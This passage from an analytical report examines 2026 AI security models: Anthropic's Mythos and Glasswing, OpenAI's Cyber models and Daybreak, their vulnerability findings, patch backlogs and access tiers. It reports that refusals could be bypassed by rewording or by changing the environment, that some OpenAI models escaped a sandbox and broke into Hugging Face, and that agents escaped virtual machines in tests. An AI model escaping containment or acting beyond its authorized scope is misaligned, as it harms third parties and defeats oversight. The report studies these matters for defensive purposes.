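Given the size of the credits, a shortage of computing power is less likely to be the main reason for the limit, though serving 50 organizations is much easier than serving the public. Anthropic also stood to gain commercially, since partners would become paying customers when the credits ran out. But it said that before a wider release it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, which fits a fear of misuse. It planned to try these safeguards on a less capable Opus model. Some outsiders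 doubted that the danger justified the limit.

### Cloudflare and Firefox

Anthropic published the first results on May 22, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and most had found hundreds each. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic withheld most of the details to avoid helping attackers. It also did not say who had judged the severity of the flaws or how many the partners had fixed, so outsiders can't check the total.

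Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's own account, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains how the company got its results but does not repeat these figures.

Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its code repositories. The model could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, then write a program to test the attack, run it and correct it if it failed. Other leading models found many of the same bugs but tended to stop after describing them.

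This took a much more elaborate harness than the one Carlini and colleagues had used. Cloudflare estimated that an ordinary coding agent, told to find flaws in a large repository, would usefully cover about 0.1% of it. In Cloudflare's harness, one agent first maps the code. About 50 others then work in parallel, each looking for one type of attack in one area. Another agent tries to disprove each finding, and others check whether an attacker's input could reach the flaw from outside.

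Cloudflare also complained that models report flaws whether or not there are any, and it had set its harness to report too much rather than miss something. The favorable false positive rate therefore probably describes the findings that survived the later checks. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke other code.

The model's refusals were inconsistent too. It refused to look for flaws in one project, then did so after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. Cloudflare's version lacked the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models, so these refusals came from the model itself. An attacker could often have got past them by rewording the request, which supports Anthropic's decision to wait for better safeguards.

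Mozilla tested an early version of the model on its Firefox browser, as part of an existing collaboration with Anthropic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found in this test. Firefox 148 contained 22 fixes from work with the older Opus 4.6.

These numbers probably overstate the difference between the two models. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla's developers built their own harness after fixing the first bugs Anthropic sent them. With that harness, even Opus 4.6 found an impressive number of unknown flaws. Mozilla credits its results to better harnesses as well as better models.

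Fuzzers had missed one of the bugs for years. A cell in a web page's table can span several rows, and Firefox limits how many rows a page may request. But a request for zero rows means "continue to the end", so a page could get around the limit by adding more than 65,535 rows. Firefox stored the count in 16 bits, which cannot hold a number that large, so it overflowed.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on symptoms such as an Address Sanitizer error, so it does not mean that anyone had a working exploit. An attacker usually needs several flaws to escape the sandbox in which Firefox runs each website. The model tried many times to escape the sandbox using a method that had worked for human researchers in earlier years, but a change to Firefox's design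 stopped it.

Mozilla said it had found no type of flaw that people could discover but the model could not, and had seen no bug that an elite researcher could not have found. The number of bugs was new. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, was much less impressed. His program transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg signed a contract but still didn't have the model weeks later. Eventually, someone who already had access scanned curl for him.

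In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the scan covered 178,000 lines of code and produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team spent hours checking them and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives about behavior that curl's documentation already described, and the other was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools.

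Those tools, including Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledges that they had easier bugs to find because they were used first. One scan of an unusually well-tested program is also weak evidence about ordinary software, and the scan did not test whether the model could build exploits. Still, it apparently missed some flaws. A few weeks later, curl's team had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, and only one of them came from the Mythos report.

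### From 6,202 flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. The table shows what happened to those it rated high or critical.

| Stage | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 | The model's estimate |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | Count |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | Reviewers' judgment |
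| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 | Reviewers' judgment |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Estimate, partly from the model's own ratings |
| Patched | 75 | Count of known patches |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did the rest. About 91 percent of the flaws they checked were real, but nearly a third of the real ones were less serious than the model had rated them.

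Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 reported flaws were real and serious, based on the 62 percent rate among the 1,752 that had been checked. This assumes that the checked flaws are typical of the rest. If the reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the true number is probably lower.

The 530 reported flaws include some that are not among the 1,094 confirmed ones, because some maintainers had asked for findings without waiting for a review. Anthropic had sent out 1,129 unchecked bugs of all severities and counted 175 of them as serious based on the model's ratings. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws that it considered serious.

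One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that could forge the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 flaws. Many reports were still within the 90 days that its disclosure policy normally allows for a fix. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches, and maintainers were also overloaded. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws not yet patched, which would make patching look faster than it was.

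Several maintainers told Anthropic they had very little capacity to spare, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. By late May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Most were detailed and well researched, but Stenberg still had to check each one, write a patch, find out when the bug had entered the code, and write an advisory. This took almost all his working time, and he wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

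### Patching by November

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings. By November the dashboard included flaws found by other Claude models as well as by Mythos Preview. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the May figures for comparison. Both columns cover all levels of severity.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
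| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from about 6 to 12 percent, but it was still low, and the 90-day window no longer explains why. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, about 60 percent of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The real share without a patch may be somewhat lower. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) notes that many reports turned out to be duplicates, and some may be false positives, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without an independent check.

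The patch count doesn't show how many users have installed the patches, and maintainers may have written some of them for reasons other than Anthropic's reports. The security firm VulnCheck found several patches that seemed to predate those reports. The company Aisle had found one of the flaws, in OpenSSL, and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

Outsiders can check whether Anthropic has changed its description of a flaw later. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can reconstruct the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can compute the hash again and see whether it matches. A match doesn't show that the flaw was real or that Anthropic found it first.

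The dashboard shows that reviewers confirmed 94 percent of the findings they checked. That figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so a maintainer may still see little value in the findings. In November, Stenberg's project, curl, received 45 reported vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service it had chosen to join. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, because its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described.

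Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 percent) described real problems, close to the dashboard's rate, but only 11 percent described vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Those standards had recently become stricter, and Anthropic's service had rated 44 of the 45 low. Many reports included a suggested patch, but most fixes still took human effort. Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

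The Apache Software Foundation tried to reduce this burden before scanning. Its project teams wrote threat models that included the risks they had already accepted. In August the foundation used Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan 230 repositories in three days. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports few false positives and says scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one. Each finding came with a draft patch. But the foundation, which thanked Anthropic for donating the scans, did not publish how many flaws the scans found, and its projects were still fixing them.

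Anthropic also announced a $35 million fund in August to help secure open-source software. The fund provides Claude credits, which can help with writing and checking patches but don't directly pay maintainers for their time.

### Claude Security

Companies that scan their own code avoid much of this delay. Anthropic's scanning tool, Claude Security, began in early 2026 as a limited preview called Claude Code Security. In the spring, Anthropic opened a public beta to its Enterprise customers. According to Open Source For You's *Anthropic Expands Open Source Protection With Claude Security Scanner*, the tool ran on Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, and Anthropic planned to offer it to smaller teams and individual subscribers.

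In the first three weeks of the beta, customers used the tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without waiting for volunteers or going through coordinated disclosure. It did not say how serious the flaws were, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 75 serious open-source flaws patched by then.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on August 21 that the tool's scans could now run on Mythos 5. A customer picks a repository and gets a list of flaws, each with its type, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. The customer never writes instructions for Mythos 5 and can't ask it to build an exploit. Anthropic also planned to let security companies build the model into their products on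 similar terms.

Anthropic argued that most of the risk comes from direct access to the model, which lets a user try to steer it toward an attack. Removing that access makes exploits harder to get, but, as with Codex Security, an attacker could still scan a copy of someone else's open-source project for unfixed flaws. Anthropic said the tool was for code that customers own, but did not explain in the announcement how it would check ownership.

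### From Glasswing to applications

Anthropic widened direct access in several steps. On June 2, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among the new members.

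Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. It also said that it had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release, and that as far as it knew, no one else had either. But a week later, on June 9, it released Fable 5, its first public Mythos-class model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It may have managed this by accepting less precise safeguards. Fable 5 blocked dual-use security work, so Anthropic did not have to distinguish a defender's request for an exploit from an attacker's.

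Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned a more standard way for other security teams to apply, but had no clear timeline. A US export control order then forced Anthropic to suspend both models. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic, the company later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations with the government's approval.

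The standard application process opened on October 6. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program, which gave security professionals versions of its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. It now added Mythos models and divided the program into three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

- Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply as well as organizations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
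- Red Team Access also covers exploit development and authorized penetration tests. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they need evidence of their experience, such as a recent CVE credit or a testing accreditation.
- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

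Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic generally keeps users' data for a time to watch for misuse, which fits its stated reason for limiting access. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, although Anthropic says most organizations defending critical infrastructure don't need that tier. New applicants must show what they can't do with Red Team Access, but Anthropic did not say whether Glasswing members had to do the same.

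In November, Anthropic began taking applications for Mythos 5.2. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. It is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that Fable's safeguards affected. Anthropic published only Mythos's scores on its security tests, so outsiders can't see how much the safeguards reduce Fable's security ability.

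## OpenAI's Cyber models, April to November 2026

OpenAI released four models trained for security work in 2026: GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. It made each one by training a general model further to improve its security skills and make it refuse fewer requests. Only customers that OpenAI has vetted can use these models. Anthropic did not train a separate model in this way for its 5.2 release; Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards.

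### Four releases and a preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in mid-April, the week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* notes that OpenAI promised broader access for verified defenders, whereas Anthropic's Project Glasswing had started with a small group of mostly large companies.

Accounts differ on when GPT-5.5-Cyber came out because OpenAI released it twice. VPN Central's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims to Find, Fix, and Verify Software Vulnerabilities Faster* listed it in May as a limited preview for authorized penetration tests and similar work. The full version followed on June 22. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) calls the earlier version a "permissive-only preview" because its main change was fewer refusals. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026)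 counts only the June version.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Mid-April | Fewer refusals; analysis of compiled programs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May (preview), June 22 (full version) | Fewer refusals, then more skill |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 10 | Far fewer refusals; training in finding zero-days and building exploits |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 5 | More skill; training to stay within the limits a researcher sets |

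Between the second and third of these releases, OpenAI briefly restricted access to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had briefed US officials on the model and, at their request, opened the preview on June 26 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*). OpenAI called Sol its most capable model yet for security. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete exploit on its own.

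OpenAI accepted this arrangement as the fastest route to a wider release, but said that such a process should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from defenders who need them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the launch, is dated July 9, so the preview lasted about two weeks. The officials presumably feared misuse, while OpenAI seems to have limited the release because it wanted their cooperation.

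### Skill and refusals

A Cyber model can be more useful than an ordinary one because it is better at security work or because it refuses fewer security requests. Many tests don't separate these effects because they score both refusals and failed attempts as zero.

OpenAI measured refusals separately in August by counting how often its models complied with requests for exploit chains, ways around login checks and other advanced work. The results are in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

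| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the external filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test, so nearly all of Sol's refusals came from its training. This is why OpenAI needed a separate model for such work instead of just turning off the filters for trusted customers.

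One request was for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A penetration tester might need such a program to show a client what an intruder could steal, but an intruder could use it too. The test measures only whether a model responds, so a high score doesn't show that its answers work or that it would still refuse someone who is obviously a criminal.

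TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* misread the 1.5 percent as Sol's rate of compliance with defenders' usual requests. The figure covers unusually risky requests that OpenAI had chosen. The company recommends using Sol without the filters to review code and analyze malware, which would make little sense if the model refused 98 percent of that work.

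The evidence on skill is more mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. It also did better at finding unknown flaws in current open-source code and judging how serious they were. But it did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and reporting them well. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

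On ExploitBench, a harder test of building exploits, Sol without the filters did best when each model had the usual 300 turns, but the gap narrowed with 600. This is a fairly clean comparison of skill, because Sol could not have come first if it had refused most of the tasks. The specialized training gave no visible advantage. Sol refuses almost every direct request for an exploit chain, yet it built exploits in this test, so its refusals may depend on how a task is presented, as Mythos Preview's did when Cloudflare tried it.

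OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer than Sol and uses more tokens. Some of its better scores may therefore reflect extra computation rather than better training.

The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber had shown clearer gains over its general counterpart, GPT-5.5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, it scored 85.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent. On SEC-bench Pro, a long test of finding flaws and proving them, the scores were 69.8 and 63.1 percent. The largest gap was on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 26 percent. Ordinary models are most likely to refuse requests for exploits, so refusals may account for part of that gap.

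InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber exploited 40.3 percent of the vulnerabilities in a test on web applications whose source code it could not see. GPT-6 Astra, the general model it came from, exploited 32 percent. The difference suggests a moderate gain in skill. In another test, with tasks based on flaws in widely used server software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks. Astra refused all of them, so the gap does not measure a difference in skill.

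GPT-6 Cyber also scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, up from 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber is better at this test than the older GPT-5.5-Cyber, but in June it reported a higher score, 39.5 percent, for the older model. The discrepancy probably arose because OpenAI switched to a new version of the test in August. Scores from before and after the switch are not comparable.

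### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI offers the Cyber models through Daybreak, a program that also includes the Codex Security scanner. TechRadar dates its start to June 2026, but The Hacker News (2026) gives May, and VPN Central described it that month. At first the program kept the structure of Trusted Access for Cyber. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with all its safeguards, verified defenders had a version that blocked less of their work, and a few had GPT-5.5-Cyber.

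Security staff still complained about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them had met high refusal rates in models from several developers. On August 10, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers:

- Daybreak Blue is for most defenders. It gives them general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the external filters, for reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to break-ins and checking patches. The model's own refusals remain.
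- Daybreak Red gives access to the Cyber models. It is for authorized work that resembles an attack, such as penetration tests, building exploits to confirm that a flaw is dangerous, and red teaming, in which a team simulates an attacker.

Individuals and organizations can apply. They must verify their identity, make legal promises about their work, keep to approved uses and let OpenAI monitor what they do. Since September 1, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device for logging in, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to get into the account. This protection matters more than it would for an ordinary chatbot because the model rarely refuses requests.

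OpenAI was worried about the models' own behavior as well as their users'. A TechRadar headline reported that some of its models had escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had not been involved, but warned that models with reduced safeguards carry risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means that a model might do something its user never wanted. OpenAI advised customers to run the models away from the open internet and important systems, and to turn on a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them.

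OpenAI worked on the same problem when training GPT-6 Cyber. Its paper *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as staying "within the scope that researchers set". For example, if a bank hires a tester to attack one of its servers, the tester's AI agent might find a password there that also opens a supplier's computer. Using it might be a good way to continue the attack, but the supplier has not agreed to the test.

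OpenAI first released the new model to selected approved Red customers, who could use it through Codex or OpenAI's API. OpenAI said it would admit the other Red customers over the coming weeks. It also let more organizations and individual researchers test Astra through Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI has a separate program for companies that sell security products and services. In June its members included Accenture, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and more than 20 others. They could build the version of GPT-5.5 for verified defenders into what they sold. Their customers would benefit from the model but could not give it instructions directly, an arrangement similar to the one Anthropic later made for Claude Security. Membership alone did not give a company access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

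By June 22, OpenAI had also set up access partnerships with the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and with European Union institutions, including the cybersecurity agency ENISA. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was working with OpenAI to test GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before their release.

### The Linux and Firefox study

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber on two well-defended targets, Firefox and the Linux kernel. Firefox has to open malicious web pages without exposing the user's data, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls what each program may do. Developers and security researchers have inspected both for years, so finding new flaws in them is more impressive than finding flaws in neglected software. But the number of flaws the model found in them is a poor guide to how many it would find in an average program.

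OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a pipeline of agents that OpenAI built to find local privilege escalation vulnerabilities in Linux. These vulnerabilities let someone who can already run programs on a computer gain more control than the owner allows. "Scout" and "analyst" agents searched for them, and later stages checked whether each one was real, tried to determine whether an attacker could exploit it, and wrote a patch.

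The agents reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55 percent. Each exploit could give an ordinary user root privileges, or complete control of the system. Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public, which roughly matches the other 360. Known flaws are less valuable to a maintainer as discoveries, though a working exploit can still show that one is more urgent than it seemed.

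All this took a single run, which cost $1.2 million in API fees. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the average at roughly $1,280 per flaw, excluding the salaries of the people who designed the pipeline. Even so, a criminal group could afford a few such exploits, and would not have to pay for the whole run if it knew where to look.

In July, OpenAI had used the same harness with GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained working exploits for 166 flaws. GPT-6 Cyber's 948 is 5.7 times as many. The shared harness makes this a much better comparison than most, but it does not isolate the effect of the security training, because the underlying general model also changed.

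Outside tests suggest that the change of general model accounts for much of the gain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with Sol on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on the easy challenges, compared with 14 percent for Sol, and 39 percent on the hard ones, compared with 17 percent for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group. Running Astra in OpenAI's Linux harness could show how much the specialized training adds, provided that Astra did not refuse the tasks.

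GPT-5.6-Cyber may also have narrowed the gap before November. In August, OpenAI said it had used the model to find more than 400 vulnerabilities that could lead to privilege escalation in "a popular operating system kernel". OpenAI did not name the kernel, and it may not have had working exploits for all of these vulnerabilities. If the kernel was Linux and OpenAI counted in the same way both times, GPT-6 Cyber found a little over twice as many.

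GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla rated high-severity. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model also found that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought. Mozilla's ratings are better evidence than the model's own estimates would be, since Mozilla has to fix the browser and has no obvious reason to exaggerate. As with the bugs Mythos Preview found, though, a high rating does not mean that anyone had a working exploit.

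### What local access means

An attacker can use the Linux exploits only after getting some access to the computer. This makes them less dangerous than a flaw that works over the internet, such as one in Brotli, a compression library used by Node.js and other software. InternetUA reports that GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models helped build and check exploits for the Brotli flaw that let an attacker run code on a remote machine.

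The difference matters more on some computers than on others. On a university server where hundreds of students have accounts, any student with one of the exploits could read everyone's files. On a laptop with one user, an attacker would first need to get in another way, such as by persuading the owner to install a malicious program. Attackers often succeed at this, and a kernel flaw then turns their limited access into full control.

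In *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, Sultan (2026) checked all 481 CVEs from roughly the first three weeks of July and concluded that, in general, none called for an emergency patch. A few were urgent for particular systems, such as servers that run virtual machines for people the owner doesn't trust. OpenAI's 948 flaws are probably more serious on average, because the company counted only those for which it had a working exploit. But most owners of single-user computers could reasonably wait for the next regular update.

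### How many were patched

The pipeline wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws, but the kernel's maintainers still had to review and accept those patches. The title *A thousand fewer paths to root* makes it sound as though the flaws are already gone.

InternetUA reports that OpenAI sent the Linux developers 304 critical findings, with suggested fixes. That is about a third of the 948, although the developers already knew about some of the others. OpenAI says the developers are "moving quickly" to patch the flaws, but the known figures don't show how many of the paths to root were closed by early November.

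The kernel's maintainers had many other bugs to fix. TechSpot (2026) cites figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the maintainers, showing that each release used to fix about 500 CVEs. By the fall of 2026, with several AI systems reporting bugs, the number was close to 2,000. OpenAI's single run found 588 previously unknown flaws, more than a typical release used to fix. The company sent its most serious findings first, which may have helped the maintainers.

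Mozilla seems to have responded quickly. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla received suggested fixes along with the findings and had begun distributing updates by November 7. Bot Mutiny relays a report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its security notice for Firefox 159. Mozilla has a large paid staff and had already dealt with hundreds of AI-discovered bugs in the spring, so it was much better prepared than most open-source projects.

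### What partners said

Mozilla's ratings and fixes confirm that OpenAI sent it real flaws, but they are not a review of GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's researchers ran the model, so Mozilla could judge the reports but could not see how much work they took or how many false leads the process produced.

The clearest praise from a customer is for GPT-5.6-Cyber and comes from Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps. He said the model took less than a day to complete tasks that his team had tried and failed to do with earlier models, on and off for weeks. He thought it better understood the practical obstacles to an exploit, and that fewer refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. His statement supports both aims of the training but does not show which mattered more. OpenAI published the statement in its announcement of the model, and SpecterOps is one of its security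 partners.

The Hacker News names Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among the customers that had access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, but gives no results from any of them. Cloudflare's detailed account of Mythos Preview would be a good model for these customers' reports.

Trail of Bits, a security consulting firm, was more specific about the previous model. Its *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes using the model to set up fuzzing for zlib, a widely used compression library. Fuzzing a particular program well takes expertise, because someone has to write the code that feeds it suitable inputs. Big Sleep's developers had thought that a fuzzer designed for its target would probably match their agent. If a model can build such fuzzers in a day, a project could use both a custom fuzzer and an agent.

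The work was part of Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with Trail of Bits to help more than 30 open-source projects, including curl, Go and Python. OpenAI pays security researchers to look for flaws, remove duplicates, and check the reports and patches before a maintainer sees them. Each project chooses its own priorities. The arrangement is close to what FFmpeg's maintainers had demanded from Google. In the first five days, the researchers collected hundreds of possible problems, and projects accepted dozens of patches.

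Although Trail of Bits is a partner that benefits from OpenAI's money and models, it expects models like GPT-5.5-Cyber to produce a "firehose of bug reports" for maintainers who are already short of time. Admitting more vetted users could therefore add to their workload, even if none of those users is malicious, unless more users check their findings before reporting them.

Outsiders can confirm at least one discovery by GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI used the model to find two flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could combine. Google fixed one of them, a high-severity flaw listed as CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI also reported three critical vulnerabilities in a popular database and at least five in a mobile operating system, but did not name the products while it was working to get the flaws fixed.

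### Safety and sales

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability as Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging dangerous capabilities. It had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber one level lower, as High. In early August, OpenAI delayed the release of Astra, its next flagship, after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Delaying a general product postpones income from many more customers than a security model could attract, so the decision is some evidence that OpenAI does not exaggerate its ratings to make its products sound powerful.

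The company also demonstrated the danger in controlled tests on its own infrastructure. Agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several vulnerabilities to escape from small virtual machines, which are commonly used to isolate programs. A customer who relied on similar isolation would have good reason to want a model that stays within its limits.

Shao reports that OpenAI sees the security market as an important way to increase its sales to businesses, and that its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, has a background in security software. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI security to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, almost twice the 2025 figure. On its Daybreak page, OpenAI invites security companies to "build GPT Cyber models" into their products.

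The desire for sales is a better explanation for why OpenAI built these models than for why it lets so few customers use the newest one. A company interested only in income would admit everyone who could pay, and would have little reason to require security keys or monitor how customers use the model. These conditions are consistent with a fear of misuse, as is the division between Blue and Red, which depends on the kind of work a customer does rather than how much it spends.

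The two motives can also support each other. Because OpenAI's general models refuse most advanced security work, a company that wants help with it has to join Daybreak, which gives OpenAI a separate product to sell. Vetting also puts OpenAI in contact with the large security firms it would like as customers. OpenAI has not explained how it chose which Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber first, so commercial interests may have influenced the choice.

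In June, OpenAI wrote that "frontier defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in the hands of a few." Five months later, it released its strongest security model to only a few customers, though it planned to admit all Red customers within weeks. That is hardly long enough for maintainers to fix hundreds of kernel flaws and for users to install the updates. The first stage therefore looks more like a trial of the model's behavior and OpenAI's monitoring before wider release than a head start for the first customers.

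## Google's Fairwind Program and Microsoft's cyber model, July to November 2026

Google and Microsoft each announced a security model in July 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Both models were small and cheap to run, unlike the models Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted. In the fall, Google also gave approved defenders early access to its newest general-purpose models.

### Many cheap runs

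Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on July 21. It is a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, that was trained further to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities. Google chose the training examples using its OSV database, which covers more than 700,000 open-source vulnerabilities, and over ten years of OSS-Fuzz results.

Popa and Flynn argue that a small model suits this work because a large program has an enormous number of code paths, the routes inputs can take through it, and a single run of any model follows only a few. A customer can run a small model many times for the price of one run of a large model, and each run may explore different paths. The CodeMender agent calls the model repeatedly and combines the results into one report.

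As an invented example, suppose one run of a large model costs $10 and has a 40 percent chance of finding a certain flaw, while one run of a small model costs $1 and has a 15 percent chance. If the runs are independent, the chance that ten small runs all miss the flaw is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 percent. Spending $10 on the small model therefore gives about an 80 percent chance of finding the flaw, twice that of the large model. In general, *n* independent runs that each succeed with probability *p* find the flaw with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

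Real runs are not independent, because they use the same model and usually similar instructions, so they tend to search the same places and misunderstand the same code. The table shows three groups of flaws, and a single run has the same average success rate on each group.

| How hard the flaws are for the small model | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
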